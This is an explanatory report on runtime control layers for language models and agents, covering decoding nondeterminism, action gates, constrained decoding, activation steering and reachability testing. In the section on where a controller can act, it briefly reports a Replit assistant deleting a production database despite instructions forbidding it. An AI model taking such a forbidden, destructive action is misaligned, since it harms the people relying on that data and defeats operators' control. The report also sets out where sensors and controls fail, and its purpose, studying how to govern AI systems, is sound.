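# What runtime control layers can guarantee about the reliability and governability of generative models

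## What is a runtime control layer, and what counts as a guarantee?

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material from statistical patterns in a large body of examples. Language models, which generate text, now answer customers, draft software and operate other programs. An agent is a model that acts through tools over several steps, for example by sending email or changing a booking. A runtime control layer is software around a deployed model that observes, constrains, blocks, corrects or records the model's behaviour. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, fixed by training.

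Usage of the term "runtime control layer" varies. *ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) applies it to a system that corrects a model's output as the model generates it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) uses the narrower term "runtime guardrail" for a mechanism that can allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action during execution. Koch counts logs and audits separately, as evidence that a guardrail exists and ran. "Runtime control layer" also covers these records, because an operator without them cannot show that any of the other controls worked.

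A runtime control layer matters because of what its operator can promise about a model whose output nobody can fully predict. That unpredictability starts with how the model generates text.

### How a model produces its output

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model takes in all the text so far, including its instructions, the user's message and whatever it has already written, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

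$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The decoder, which is separate software, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the loop repeats.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The model gives them scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, a decoder that samples will choose them with probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent, so the same customer making the same request will be refused in roughly one run in fifty. The chance of a refusal drops to about 0.1 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 8 percent at a temperature of 2.

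In an agent, the difference soon affects actions as well as wording. The surrounding software treats the tokens as an instruction, runs a tool to carry it out, and adds the result to the text from which the model computes its next scores. One unlikely token early on can therefore change the rest of the run.

An operator can switch off sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the decoder take the highest-scoring token every time. In principle, the same request should then always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token,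 where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit is enough to swap their ranking. The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all thousand answers came out identical. On a smaller model, the improved version of their software took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still finds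 evaluators wrongly treating temperature zero as reproducible.

Repeated runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the decoder or the arithmetic. A provider may put a new version of a model behind the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. The database an agent consults may have changed, or a search may return different documents. Even perfect repeatability does not ensure that an answer is correct. If the wrong fare rule has the highest score, a perfectly repeatable assistant will give that rule to every customer who asks.

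### Where a controller can act

An airline's service assistant, for example, is an agent that talks with customers and can look up, change and cancel their bookings. A controller can intervene at six places between a customer's message and the close of the case.

A control layer can act on the input. The airline can add instructions, choose which documents the model receives, or remove suspicious material. This takes little effort and often helps, but an instruction only shifts the probabilities of later tokens. The main criticism of popular agent frameworks in *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), a paper on company agents, is that the constraint "lives in the prompt, not in the execution boundary", so nothing stops an agent from calling a destructive tool directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which an assistant from the software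 company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it.

A controller can also change the scores for the next token before the decoder picks one. Cruz writes this as adding a correction $u_t$ to the scores $z_t$. The correction can be a small adjustment or a mask, which sets a token's score to minus infinity and its probability to exactly zero. Masking the refusal token in the customer-support case redistributes its 2 percent among the other three options, leaving them at about 65, 21 and 14 percent. No run can then produce that token, but the model can still spell out a refusal in other words.

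Before a model computes the scores, it converts the text into activations, which are long lists of numbers. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a controller with two parts that works on these activations. A sensor uses them to estimate some quality of the text, such as how negative it is. If the estimate falls outside a permitted range, an actuator adds the smallest correction to the activations that brings it back. The method needs access to the model's internals, which customers of hosted services usually lack. It also controls only the estimate of the quality, so its reliability depends on the sensor's accuracy.

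A control layer can also check the finished output before the customer sees it, then reject it, replace it or have the model try again. This check covers the complete text, which is an advantage over working token by token, but every retry takes time and costs money.

For an agent, the most consequential place for a check is between proposing an action and carrying it out. A check that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action there is a gate. Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent whose gate lets purchase orders go only to approved vendors and holds any purchase above 5,000 euros until a person approves it. Both rules are precise and depend on facts available before the action. Koch leaves another requirement, that the ranking of suppliers be fair and contestable, mostly to design, audit and human review, because no simple test before the action could settle it.

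The last of the six places is the trace, the ordered record of what the system did in one run. A trace can't prevent a failure during that run, but it lets people find one afterwards and can show which rule applied. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls for a record at every checkpoint, including the policy clauses involved, so that an operator who disputes a decision can reproduce it and trace it to the clause responsible. These six places are a small part of what people can control. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, describes ten layers at which people can measure and control an AI system, from the physical hardware up to regulation.

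Training, by contrast, changes the weights and so shifts the model's tendencies in every later conversation. Amo Alonso and Pavone grant that it has been successful, but they object that it takes a lot of computing and that small later changes to the weights can undo the result. Their deeper objection is that what counts as acceptable depends on the user, the task and the circumstances, and no training procedure can list all of those in advance. For example, a gate can look up the terms of a ticket that the airline sold this morning, which training that finished last spring cannot have covered.

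A runtime layer is also limited by what the model can produce. A gate that blocks a bad rebooking, for example, still depends on the model to produce a good one. *GenCtrl* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that a given control method can reach the desired output at all.

### Reliability, governability and off-objective output

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it was meant to do over repeated use in stated conditions. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, Rabanser and colleagues divide it into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to small changes in the surroundings, predictability of failures, and limits on how much harm a failure does. They treat all four as separate from capability, since a very capable system can still be erratic. Their formula for consistency on a single task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of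 runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. The definition of reliability therefore needs the words "what it was meant to do". Reliability also depends on the stated conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues measure it under natural variation and ordinary faults but not deliberate attacks.

Governability is how far the people responsible for a system can set, inspect, change, enforce and stop what it does, and show afterwards that they did. The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) lists "reliable" and "governable" as separate principles, and its definition of "governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. NATO's AI strategy has similar wording. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which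 deals with robots, divides governability further, with separate entries for changing the rules without rewriting the agent, inspecting decisions afterwards, and interrupting a run.

Some researchers use "governable" more narrowly. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) calls a model governable on a task if its errors come with a signal that a control could act on, and concludes that no amount of guardrails will catch errors without one. This is too strong for errors that a rule can describe. For example, a gate that compares purchase orders with the vendor list will stop an order to an unlisted vendor even without such a signal. The conclusion is more convincing for errors that no rule describes.

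A system can have either reliability or governability without the other. Suppose every action of the airline's assistant passes through a gate, the rules have version numbers, a supervisor can halt any conversation, and the trace is complete, but the assistant moves one customer in four to the wrong day. It is governable but unreliable. Now suppose the airline buys a fare-quoting assistant as a sealed service, with no trace, no off switch and no way to alter a rule, and it quotes correctly for a year. That assistant is reliable but ungovernable, and when the airline changes its fares, it won't be able to change the assistant's rules to match.

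An off-objective output is fluent and well formed and breaks no enforced rule, but does not achieve what the user or operator wanted. Amo Alonso and Pavone give the example of Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable in 2024 because its customer-service chatbot had misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. A misstated policy can read exactly like a correct one, so a check on grammar or format would not catch the error.

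### Four strengths of claim

A guarantee is a statement that a named property holds, together with the assumptions under which it holds and the probability of failure, if any. People use the word for claims of very different strength.

Some claims are true in every run under stated assumptions. For example, Koch's purchasing agent will never send a purchase order to an unapproved vendor, provided that every order passes through the gate, the vendor list is correct and the gate's code has no errors. We can make this claim without knowing how the model computes its scores or how often it proposes a bad order, but it depends entirely on the assumptions. If the agent can also use a web browser to place orders on a vendor's own site, those orders bypass the gate and the claim no longer holds, even if the gate works perfectly.

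Other claims are true with a stated probability. Suppose an operator checks 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures. If the system failed in 1 percent of conversations, the chance of finding none in such a sample would be less than 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049), so the operator can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. This assumes that future conversations resemble the ones in the sample. A rate just below 1 percent would still mean nearly a thousand failures in every hundred thousand conversations. Perrier nevertheless thinks bounds of this kind may be more practical than absolute ones for inherently random systems. There may be few alternatives for properties that no exact rule can capture.

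A claim can also hold against an adversary, but it has to state what the attacker can do, for instance write any message to the assistant but not edit the vendor list or the gate's code. Failure rates from ordinary traffic are little help here, because an attacker can search for the one message in a million that works and then send it repeatedly. Amo Alonso and Pavone face the same difficulty when they ask which outputs a user can obtain from a model however the conversation begins. A single adversarial opening can mean that no outputs qualify, so they settle for outputs that are obtainable from a chosen share of openings. They also write that certificates of this kind hold for any distribution of prompts. That seems too strong for their own example, because it counts openings drawn from one particular distribution and an attacker need not draw from it.

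Finally, some claims rest on improvements observed in tests. Cruz reports that token-level control raised the share of first attempts in the required data format from 56.7 to 76.7 percent. The experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters and 120 trials, and the controller made results worse when the format required multi-line text. Cruz states that the system does not ensure factual accuracy. These results are a good reason to try the method, but they are too limited to guarantee similar gains with other models or tasks.

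A stronger claim is not always more useful. An airline, for example, might well prefer a measured improvement in how often customers get the right flight over a proof that every message has its brackets in the right place.

### The airline assistant's three requirements

The airline sets three requirements for its assistant.

- (A) Its tool calls are correctly formatted, so that the booking system can read them.
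- (B) It never cancels a booking that the fare rules protect.
- (C) It solves the customer's actual problem.

Suppose a customer asks an assistant to move them to a Tuesday morning flight to Boston, with a window seat. The assistant sends the booking system a correctly formatted request, which meets A, and cancels nothing it shouldn't, which meets B. But it books a window seat on a Tuesday evening flight, so it fails C. The three requirements need different kinds of checks.

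## Can a controller guarantee the format of a model's output?

Of the airline's three requirements, a controller comes closest to guaranteeing A, that tool calls are correctly formatted. The usual method is constrained decoding, which masks every next token that would make a valid output impossible. It is now a standard feature of commercial services. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise, in developer guides titled *Structured outputs*, that output will follow a format the developer supplies, but both guides list exceptions.

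### How constrained decoding works

The operator first describes the permitted outputs. For tool calls, the description is usually a JSON Schema. JSON is a text format that stores data in named fields, and a schema lists the fields, their types and which are required. For a programming language, the operator needs a grammar, a set of rules for building valid texts from smaller parts.

Suppose the airline's cancellation tool accepts a single field, as in `{"booking": "K7M2QX"}`, whose value must be six capital letters or digits. Software compiles this schema into a state machine, which tracks the current position in the output and which characters may come next. At the start, it allows only an opening brace. Inside the value, it allows only capital letters and digits, and after the sixth character it allows only a closing quotation mark. Formats with nested brackets also need a stack, which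 is a list of the brackets still open.

At each step the software works out which tokens would keep the text on a path to some valid output. It masks all the others and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The decoder then samples from this new distribution:

$$q(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)\, m(v \mid x)}{\sum_u p(u \mid x)\, m(u \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $p(v \mid x)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, and $m(v \mid x)$ is 1 if $v$ is allowed and 0 if not. The state machine moves forward and the loop repeats. The model ends its output with a special token, which the mask allows only when the text is complete.

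At the start, some valid output is reachable, and the controller allows only tokens that keep one reachable, so there is always at least one token to choose. If the model ends its output, the text must be complete and therefore valid. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it holds equally for a good model, a bad one, and one that an attacker has manipulated through its input.

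### When the guarantee holds

The argument holds only if the state machine matches the schema, and many tools support only part of the JSON Schema language. Anthropic's service, for example, rejects schemas that set minimum or maximum values for numbers. Most of its software libraries remove these limits before sending the schema and add them to the field descriptions, and some then check the finished answer against the original schema. If the airline's schema allows at most nine passengers per booking, the mask no longer enforces that limit, and the model receives it only as an instruction, at best with a check afterwards.

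In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 10,000 schemas from real software and measured how much support for them differs among six constrained-decoding tools. For each tool, they counted the schemas it accepted and those for which it then produced a valid output. The table gives both results for three of the tools and for a small model without constraints.

| | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: valid output |
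|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's service refused most of the hard schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. The open-source tools accepted far more and failed on many of them, sometimes because they ran out of time. For an operator who wants a guarantee, an early refusal is better than a later failure because it happens before any customer is involved. The figures date from January 2025 and the tools have changed since, but *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) still reports that a standard script could not produce a working grammar for some schemas.

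A tool can also accept a schema but enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues ran four of the tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid output in 38 categories, and Guidance did in one.

The software must also apply a schema that describes characters to a model that writes tokens. One token may contain the end of a value, the quotation mark and the closing brace. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni explain in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that a tool must work out how the model's tokens line up with the units of the grammar, or its masks will be unsound. A mask can also be too strict. If it forbids tokens that cross a boundary between units, the model has to write the same text in smaller tokens than it normally would, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this can make answers significantly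 less accurate.

Finally, the output has to finish. Operators cap the number of tokens, and a response that reaches the cap stops there, perhaps halfway through a booking number. Both companies warn of this, and also that a model may refuse a request for safety reasons with a reply that may not fit the schema. Anthropic marks both cases with a code that the airline's software can test for. It provides no such code for a third exception, in which the output capitalises a field's value differently from the schema's list of permitted values. A booking system that compares fare names letter by letter could reject such a call or, worse, treat the name as a different fare.

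### How masking changes the content

Masking accounts for whether a valid ending is possible, but not for how likely the model is to reach one, and this can greatly change the content of the output. Suppose a model starts its output with "a" 90 percent of the time and with "b" 10 percent of the time. Only 1 percent of its continuations after "a" are valid, while all of its continuations after "b" are. Both first tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask allows both, and "a" still comes first 90 percent of the time. The decoder then forces a continuation of "a" that is valid, which the model would have produced only 1 percent of the time without the mask.

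We could instead let the model write freely and keep only the valid outputs. Of every 1,000 attempts, 900 would start with "a" and 9 of those would be valid, while 100 would start with "b" and all would be valid. So only 9 of the 109 valid outputs, about 8 percent, start with "a". This is true conditioning on validity. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general rule:

$$p(v \mid x, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

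Here $h(x)$ is the probability that the model, continuing from $x$ without constraints, reaches a valid ending. For "a" the rule gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, or about 0.083. Masking in effect replaces $h(x)$ with 1 whenever $h(x)$ is above zero.

The error from masking builds up over a long output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that masking divides the model's probability for each valid output by the share of probability on allowed tokens at each step. If that share was only 1 percent at one step, the output becomes a hundred times more likely relative to one for which the mask never removed any probability.

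Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, show the effect in a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and without constraints it complied about 90 percent of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. Under masking, the model complied only 30 percent of the time. It often began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000, which does not end in 1.

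If a customer of a booking system writes "the 3rd or the 4th" and the field holds one date, the mask will make the model output one date. Without the mask, the model might have generated a request for clarification.

### Sampling closer to the model's own preferences

The simplest fix is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards outputs until one is valid. This takes about nine attempts on average in the toy case, but it can be impractical for strict formats. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model for test files for a database program and got 2 valid files in 500 attempts.

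Grammar-aligned methods try to get the same result with less computation. $h$ is difficult to compute because an exact value would require adding up the model's probabilities over every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts with plain masking and updates its estimates after each output. Once the decoder has tried "a" and found that the valid continuations have little probability, ASAp lowers the weight of "a" for the next attempt. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but convergence can take thousands of samples. On the database files, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than plain masking. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) accept some distortion to reduce computation.

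A method by Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead starts from a masked output, cuts it at a random point and writes a new ending under the mask. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, using a rule that corrects for the bias of masking. Every version is valid, so the operator can stop at any time. If the method rewrites the toy output from the beginning each time, and a single token accounts for the whole 1 percent after "a", the share of outputs starting with "a" falls from 90 percent to about 34 percent after ten rounds and 16 percent after twenty. The share eventually approaches the correct value, but each round adds to the customer's wait.

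Estimating $h$ in advance takes less computation. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and trained a small predictor to estimate, from the position in the grammar and the candidate token, whether the final output would be valid. During decoding, the predictor adjusts the probabilities only of tokens that the mask already allows, so the output is still guaranteed to have a valid form. On 14 small grammars for logical formulas, the results were on average four to five times closer to the model's true conditional distribution than those from plain masking. The fastest version with access to the full grammar state took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. In a test on only four database queries, the gains were less consistent, and plain masking remained best on one.

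*GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask on, which changes the weights, so it is not a runtime control layer. All the other methods here aim to preserve the model's relative probabilities among valid outputs. If the model is more likely to choose the wrong flight than the right one, even a perfect grammar-aligned method will preserve that error.

### What a required format does to answers

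Results on how masking affects answer quality are mixed. Geng and colleagues found small gains on three reasoning tasks. On school mathematics problems, for example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80.1 percent without masking and 81.6 to 83.8 percent with it, depending on the tool.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, and separated the possible harm from the instruction to use a format from that of the mask. In the six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the instruction alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Masking raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. Accuracy was 61.5 percent when the models answered freely, 57.3 percent with the instruction but no mask, and 55.7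 percent with both. Most of the loss therefore came from the instruction, and better sampling under the mask can recover only a small part of it.

Separating answering from formatting helped more. When the models first answered freely and then rewrote the answer in the required format, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. This requires a second call to the model. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to function calls, where correct formatting is part of the task. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that format constraints can make an open-weight model less likely to call a tool at all. An assistant could then return a correctly formatted reply about a cancellation it never requested.

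Most newer commercial models lost little or nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, but GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score dropped by 59 points under a mask for XML, another data format. The model put phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of a solution. Its predecessor did not have this problem with the same prompt. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the losses to a lack of spare capacity. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent in every format, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points. But Lee and colleagues found no loss in the same Haiku model. The two papers used different prompts and partly different tasks, and an operator can't predict from either how a particular assistant will be affected. The operator has to test its own schema on its own model, and test again when either changes.

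Even when imposing a format causes no measurable loss, correct form is weak evidence of correct content. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a paper on small models, calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema". *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a reference. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, matched the schema 99.3 percent of the time but got only 79.8 percent of values exactly right. In one example, a model listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" where the text supported only "country music artist". The comparison is strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American", so the true error rate is lower. The researchers work for a company that appears to have its own model in the ranking, which is a reason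 for caution about the order of the models. It matters less for the gap between form and content, which all the leading models show.

### ATLAS-RTC

Cruz's ATLAS-RTC monitors the output for signs that it is going wrong and intervenes only as strongly as needed, rather than masking at every step.

The controller divides the output into stages, such as the start, a field name or a value, each with a list of allowed tokens. At every step, it uses hand-written rules to compute a drift score between 0 and 1. The score rises when the model is unusually uncertain about the next token, or when tokens outside the list have a large share of the probability. A small classifier, trained on earlier outputs that kept or broke the format, gives a second estimate of the chance of failure. The controller uses the higher of the two as its measure of risk.

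The controller does nothing when the risk is low. As the risk rises, it first nudges the scores towards allowed tokens, then lowers the temperature, and then masks disallowed tokens. If the risk passes a critical level, it deletes the last few tokens and has the model regenerate them under a strict mask. It made about 0.8 such corrections per run and never went back more than three tokens. It mostly avoids intervening inside values, because Cruz found that doing so damaged the content.

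Cruz's gain in valid JSON, from 56.7 to 76.7 percent, was measured on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without retries. The paper describes an experiment of 120 trials in total, but its results section reports 180 for JSON output and another 180 for tool calls. For tool calls, the paper's summary reports a rise from 28.3 to 58.3 percent, but the results section puts the uncontrolled model at 20.6 percent, which matches the combined results for the individual tools.

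These results varied widely. The share of valid calls rose from 0 to 96.7 percent (90 in the summary) for a search tool and from 45 to 78.3 percent for a database tool. Much of the gain came from suppressing openings such as "Sure" before the JSON. On the hardest JSON task, the controller cut the average time from 5.5 seconds to 0.7 because the model no longer produced long malformed answers. But the share of valid calls to an email tool fell from 16.7 percent to zero, and calls to it took more than twice as long. Most of these calls lacked a required field, such as the summary, and the controller could not supply it.

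The main weakness of the evaluation is that Cruz compared ATLAS-RTC only with ordinary decoding, not with hard constraints. The JSON tasks asked for simple sets of fields, such as a name, an age and a city, which standard masking tools handle easily. A mask active from the first token would prevent the model from opening with "Sure" and block the closing brace until every required field was there. On these tasks, hard masking should produce valid form close to 100 percent of the time, as long as the output finishes in time.

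Cruz avoids strict masks on the grounds that they harm free text. The concern is fair, but a JSON grammar already allows almost any character inside a text value, so ordinary masking also leaves the model fairly free there. Cruz measured only the form of the output, so it is unknown whether the softer controller produces better content. Forcing the model to fill in the missing email summary might have led it to invent one.

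ATLAS-RTC improves success rates but does not guarantee a valid format. Nearly a quarter of the JSON outputs failed, and no stated condition rules those failures out, because a nudge leaves a forbidden token possible and the drift score can miss a problem. If we treat the 180 JSON trials as independent, the true success rate on those tasks is probably between about 70 and 82 percent. With hard masking, the airline would only need to check that the conditions hold to know in advance that a completed call will fit the schema.

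### A valid call for the wrong booking

Constrained decoding can guarantee the format of a tool call, but not that its values are correct. Suppose a customer writes, "Please cancel my trip to Denver, booking K7M2QX," and the assistant sends the cancellation tool `{"booking": "K7M2QK"}`. The call is valid JSON, with the right field name and six characters of the right kind, but the booking belongs to somebody else.

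The airline can tighten the schema by looking up the customer's bookings after login and allowing only those numbers in the field. That would have made K7M2QK impossible. But this customer also has a booking to Boston, R4T9WB, which the tighter schema allows. If the assistant writes that number, the call is valid and the customer loses the wrong trip.

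## How far can feedback steer the content a model generates?

A correctly formatted reply can still be rude, evasive or wrong. Some controllers use feedback to influence content. They measure a quantity while the system runs, compare it with a target and correct the difference. A thermostat controls temperature this way, using a thermometer and a heater but no theory of how heat moves through the building. Feedback would likewise let operators control a language model without understanding its billions of weights.

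### Correcting a reading inside the model

A model computes its next-token scores in a series of steps called layers, each of which turns one set of activations into the next. The activation controller of Amo Alonso and Pavone, with its sensor and actuator, works between layers. Engineers first take texts with known labels, for example for negativity, record the activations that each text produces, and fit a linear sensor:

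$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $r$ is the reading. The operator chooses an allowed band from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$. The correction $u$ is then:

$$u = \begin{cases} (r_{\max} - r)\, w / \|w\|^2 & \text{if } r > r_{\max} \\ (r_{\min} - r)\, w / \|w\|^2 & \text{if } r < r_{\min} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The term $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose there are only two activations, the sensor's weights are (3, 4), the reading is 0.9 and the upper limit is 0.6. The sum of squares is 25, so the correction is −0.3/25 × (3, 4), or (−0.036, −0.048). This changes the reading by 3 × (−0.036) + 4 × (−0.048) = −0.3, bringing it to 0.6. If the reading had been 0.5, the controller would have made no correction.

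This arithmetic works for any model and any prompt, but it guarantees only the sensor's reading at that layer. Later layers can undo the change, so the controller measures and corrects again at each layer it covers. The sensor can also miss part of the property. Moving the activations by (4, −3) leaves the reading unchanged, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. If some of what makes a text negative lies in that direction, the controller can't detect or remove it. Amo Alonso and Pavone assume that models encode features such as sentiment approximately as straight directions among their activations, and they list non-linear sensors as future work.

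Even an accurate sensor may measure something other than what the operator cares about. Suppose the airline limits negativity, and a customer asks for a refund on a ticket that doesn't allow one. The correct answer is bad news. The controller might soften the refusal or make a false "Yes, of course" more likely, and either reply could keep the reading inside the band.

### What steering does to the rest of the text

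Amo Alonso and Pavone summarise earlier experiments in which the controller reduced negativity in Llama-3-8B's text while keeping it about as natural as before. On a robot model, the controller slowed the robot down without lowering its success rate. They attribute these results to the small size of the corrections.

Much of the research on steering uses a simpler method, which adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activations whatever the reading:

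$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes the effect of increasing it in a simplified model. The chance that the desired concept appears rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Meanwhile, the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Training has already brought its prediction error to a minimum, where the slope is zero, so a very small push adds almost no error. For small $\alpha$, the added error grows with $\alpha^2$, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it.

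At very high strengths, the output depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt, so an assistant could not help a customer who had missed a connection. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models strongly towards joy, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter".

Tests on eleven real models mostly matched the theory, although the theory assumes that every concept has its own separate set of words. The best steering strength also varied with the prompt, which is an argument for using feedback rather than a fixed strength.

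*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers tried to introduce 60 concepts into generic writing tasks, and a larger model scored the results. When steering introduced a concept, the text became much less fluent and often ignored the original task. One model, steered towards carrots, repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Naming the topic in the prompt worked better and left the text more fluent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar gap, with an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

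The airline's assistant would almost certainly be an instruction-tuned model, one trained further to follow requests. Macocco and colleagues found that steering such models towards a concept had almost no effect. But the airline is more likely to want to suppress rudeness than to introduce a topic, and all three steering methods removed toxic language more effectively than prompting did, although the effect was weaker on instruction-tuned models. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also found suppression easier, as text became incoherent at lower steering strengths when researchers induced an extreme trait than when they suppressed one.

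An operator may not notice the damage, because the usual measure of it is unreliable. Researchers often check steered text with perplexity, which is low when another model can easily predict the text. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and judged fluency. Repetition is very predictable, so a passage that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while a fluent sentence about a rabbit had 17.5. They found that the share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency, but warn that this measure may miss subtler damage. *Steering at the Source* found that neither knowledge tests nor fluency scores predicted when steered text would lose coherence.

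Steering can also change the length of replies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of making replies more compassionate lengthened them from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high steering strengths, but two other methods did not.

Some researchers limit the correction to protect the text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) keeps the activations within a fixed range along the steering direction and penalises repetition. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) caps the steering strength for robots because stronger interventions made them worse at their tasks. A cap can conflict with the guarantee on the reading. The correction in the two-activation example has a length of 0.06. If the operator allows at most 0.04, the reading falls by only 0.2, to 0.7, and stays outside the band.

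More elaborate feedback still depends on the sensor. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, 2025) treats popular steering methods as proportional controllers, whose correction grows with the current error. It adds a term for the accumulated error, which helps when a small error persists, and a term for how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshoot. This combination, known as PID control, outperformed existing steering methods on several model families. But the controller still corrects errors in the measured activations, so a biased sensor would make it correct towards the wrong target.

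### Can the model reach the target at all?

*GenCtrl*, which Amo Alonso co-wrote, presents a test of whether a model can reach a target with the available interventions. The test needs no access to the model's internals.

The reachable set from a given opening contains every result that some sequence of interventions can produce in a given number of turns. The interventions may be prompts, follow-up messages or steering vectors. A result is a property of the output that software can measure, such as length or formality. The controllable set contains the results that are reachable from every opening or, in the relaxed version that the researchers use, from a chosen share of openings. For example, if a sentence length of 5 is reachable from three of four possible openings, it is controllable at the 75 percent level but not at the 90 percent level.

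The researchers estimate these sets by sampling. They divide the possible results into $N$ cells, run $m$ independent conversations with randomly chosen interventions, and record which cells the results fall into. Each such conversation is a rollout. If a cell has a probability of at least $p$ in each rollout, the chance that all $m$ rollouts miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one such cell is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below a failure probability $\delta$ gives the bound:

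$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

With 20 cells, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is ln(0.0025)/ln(0.95), or 116.8, so 117 rollouts are enough. The bound is conservative. In the researchers' own check on Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, the bound was 104 rollouts, but about 40 were enough.

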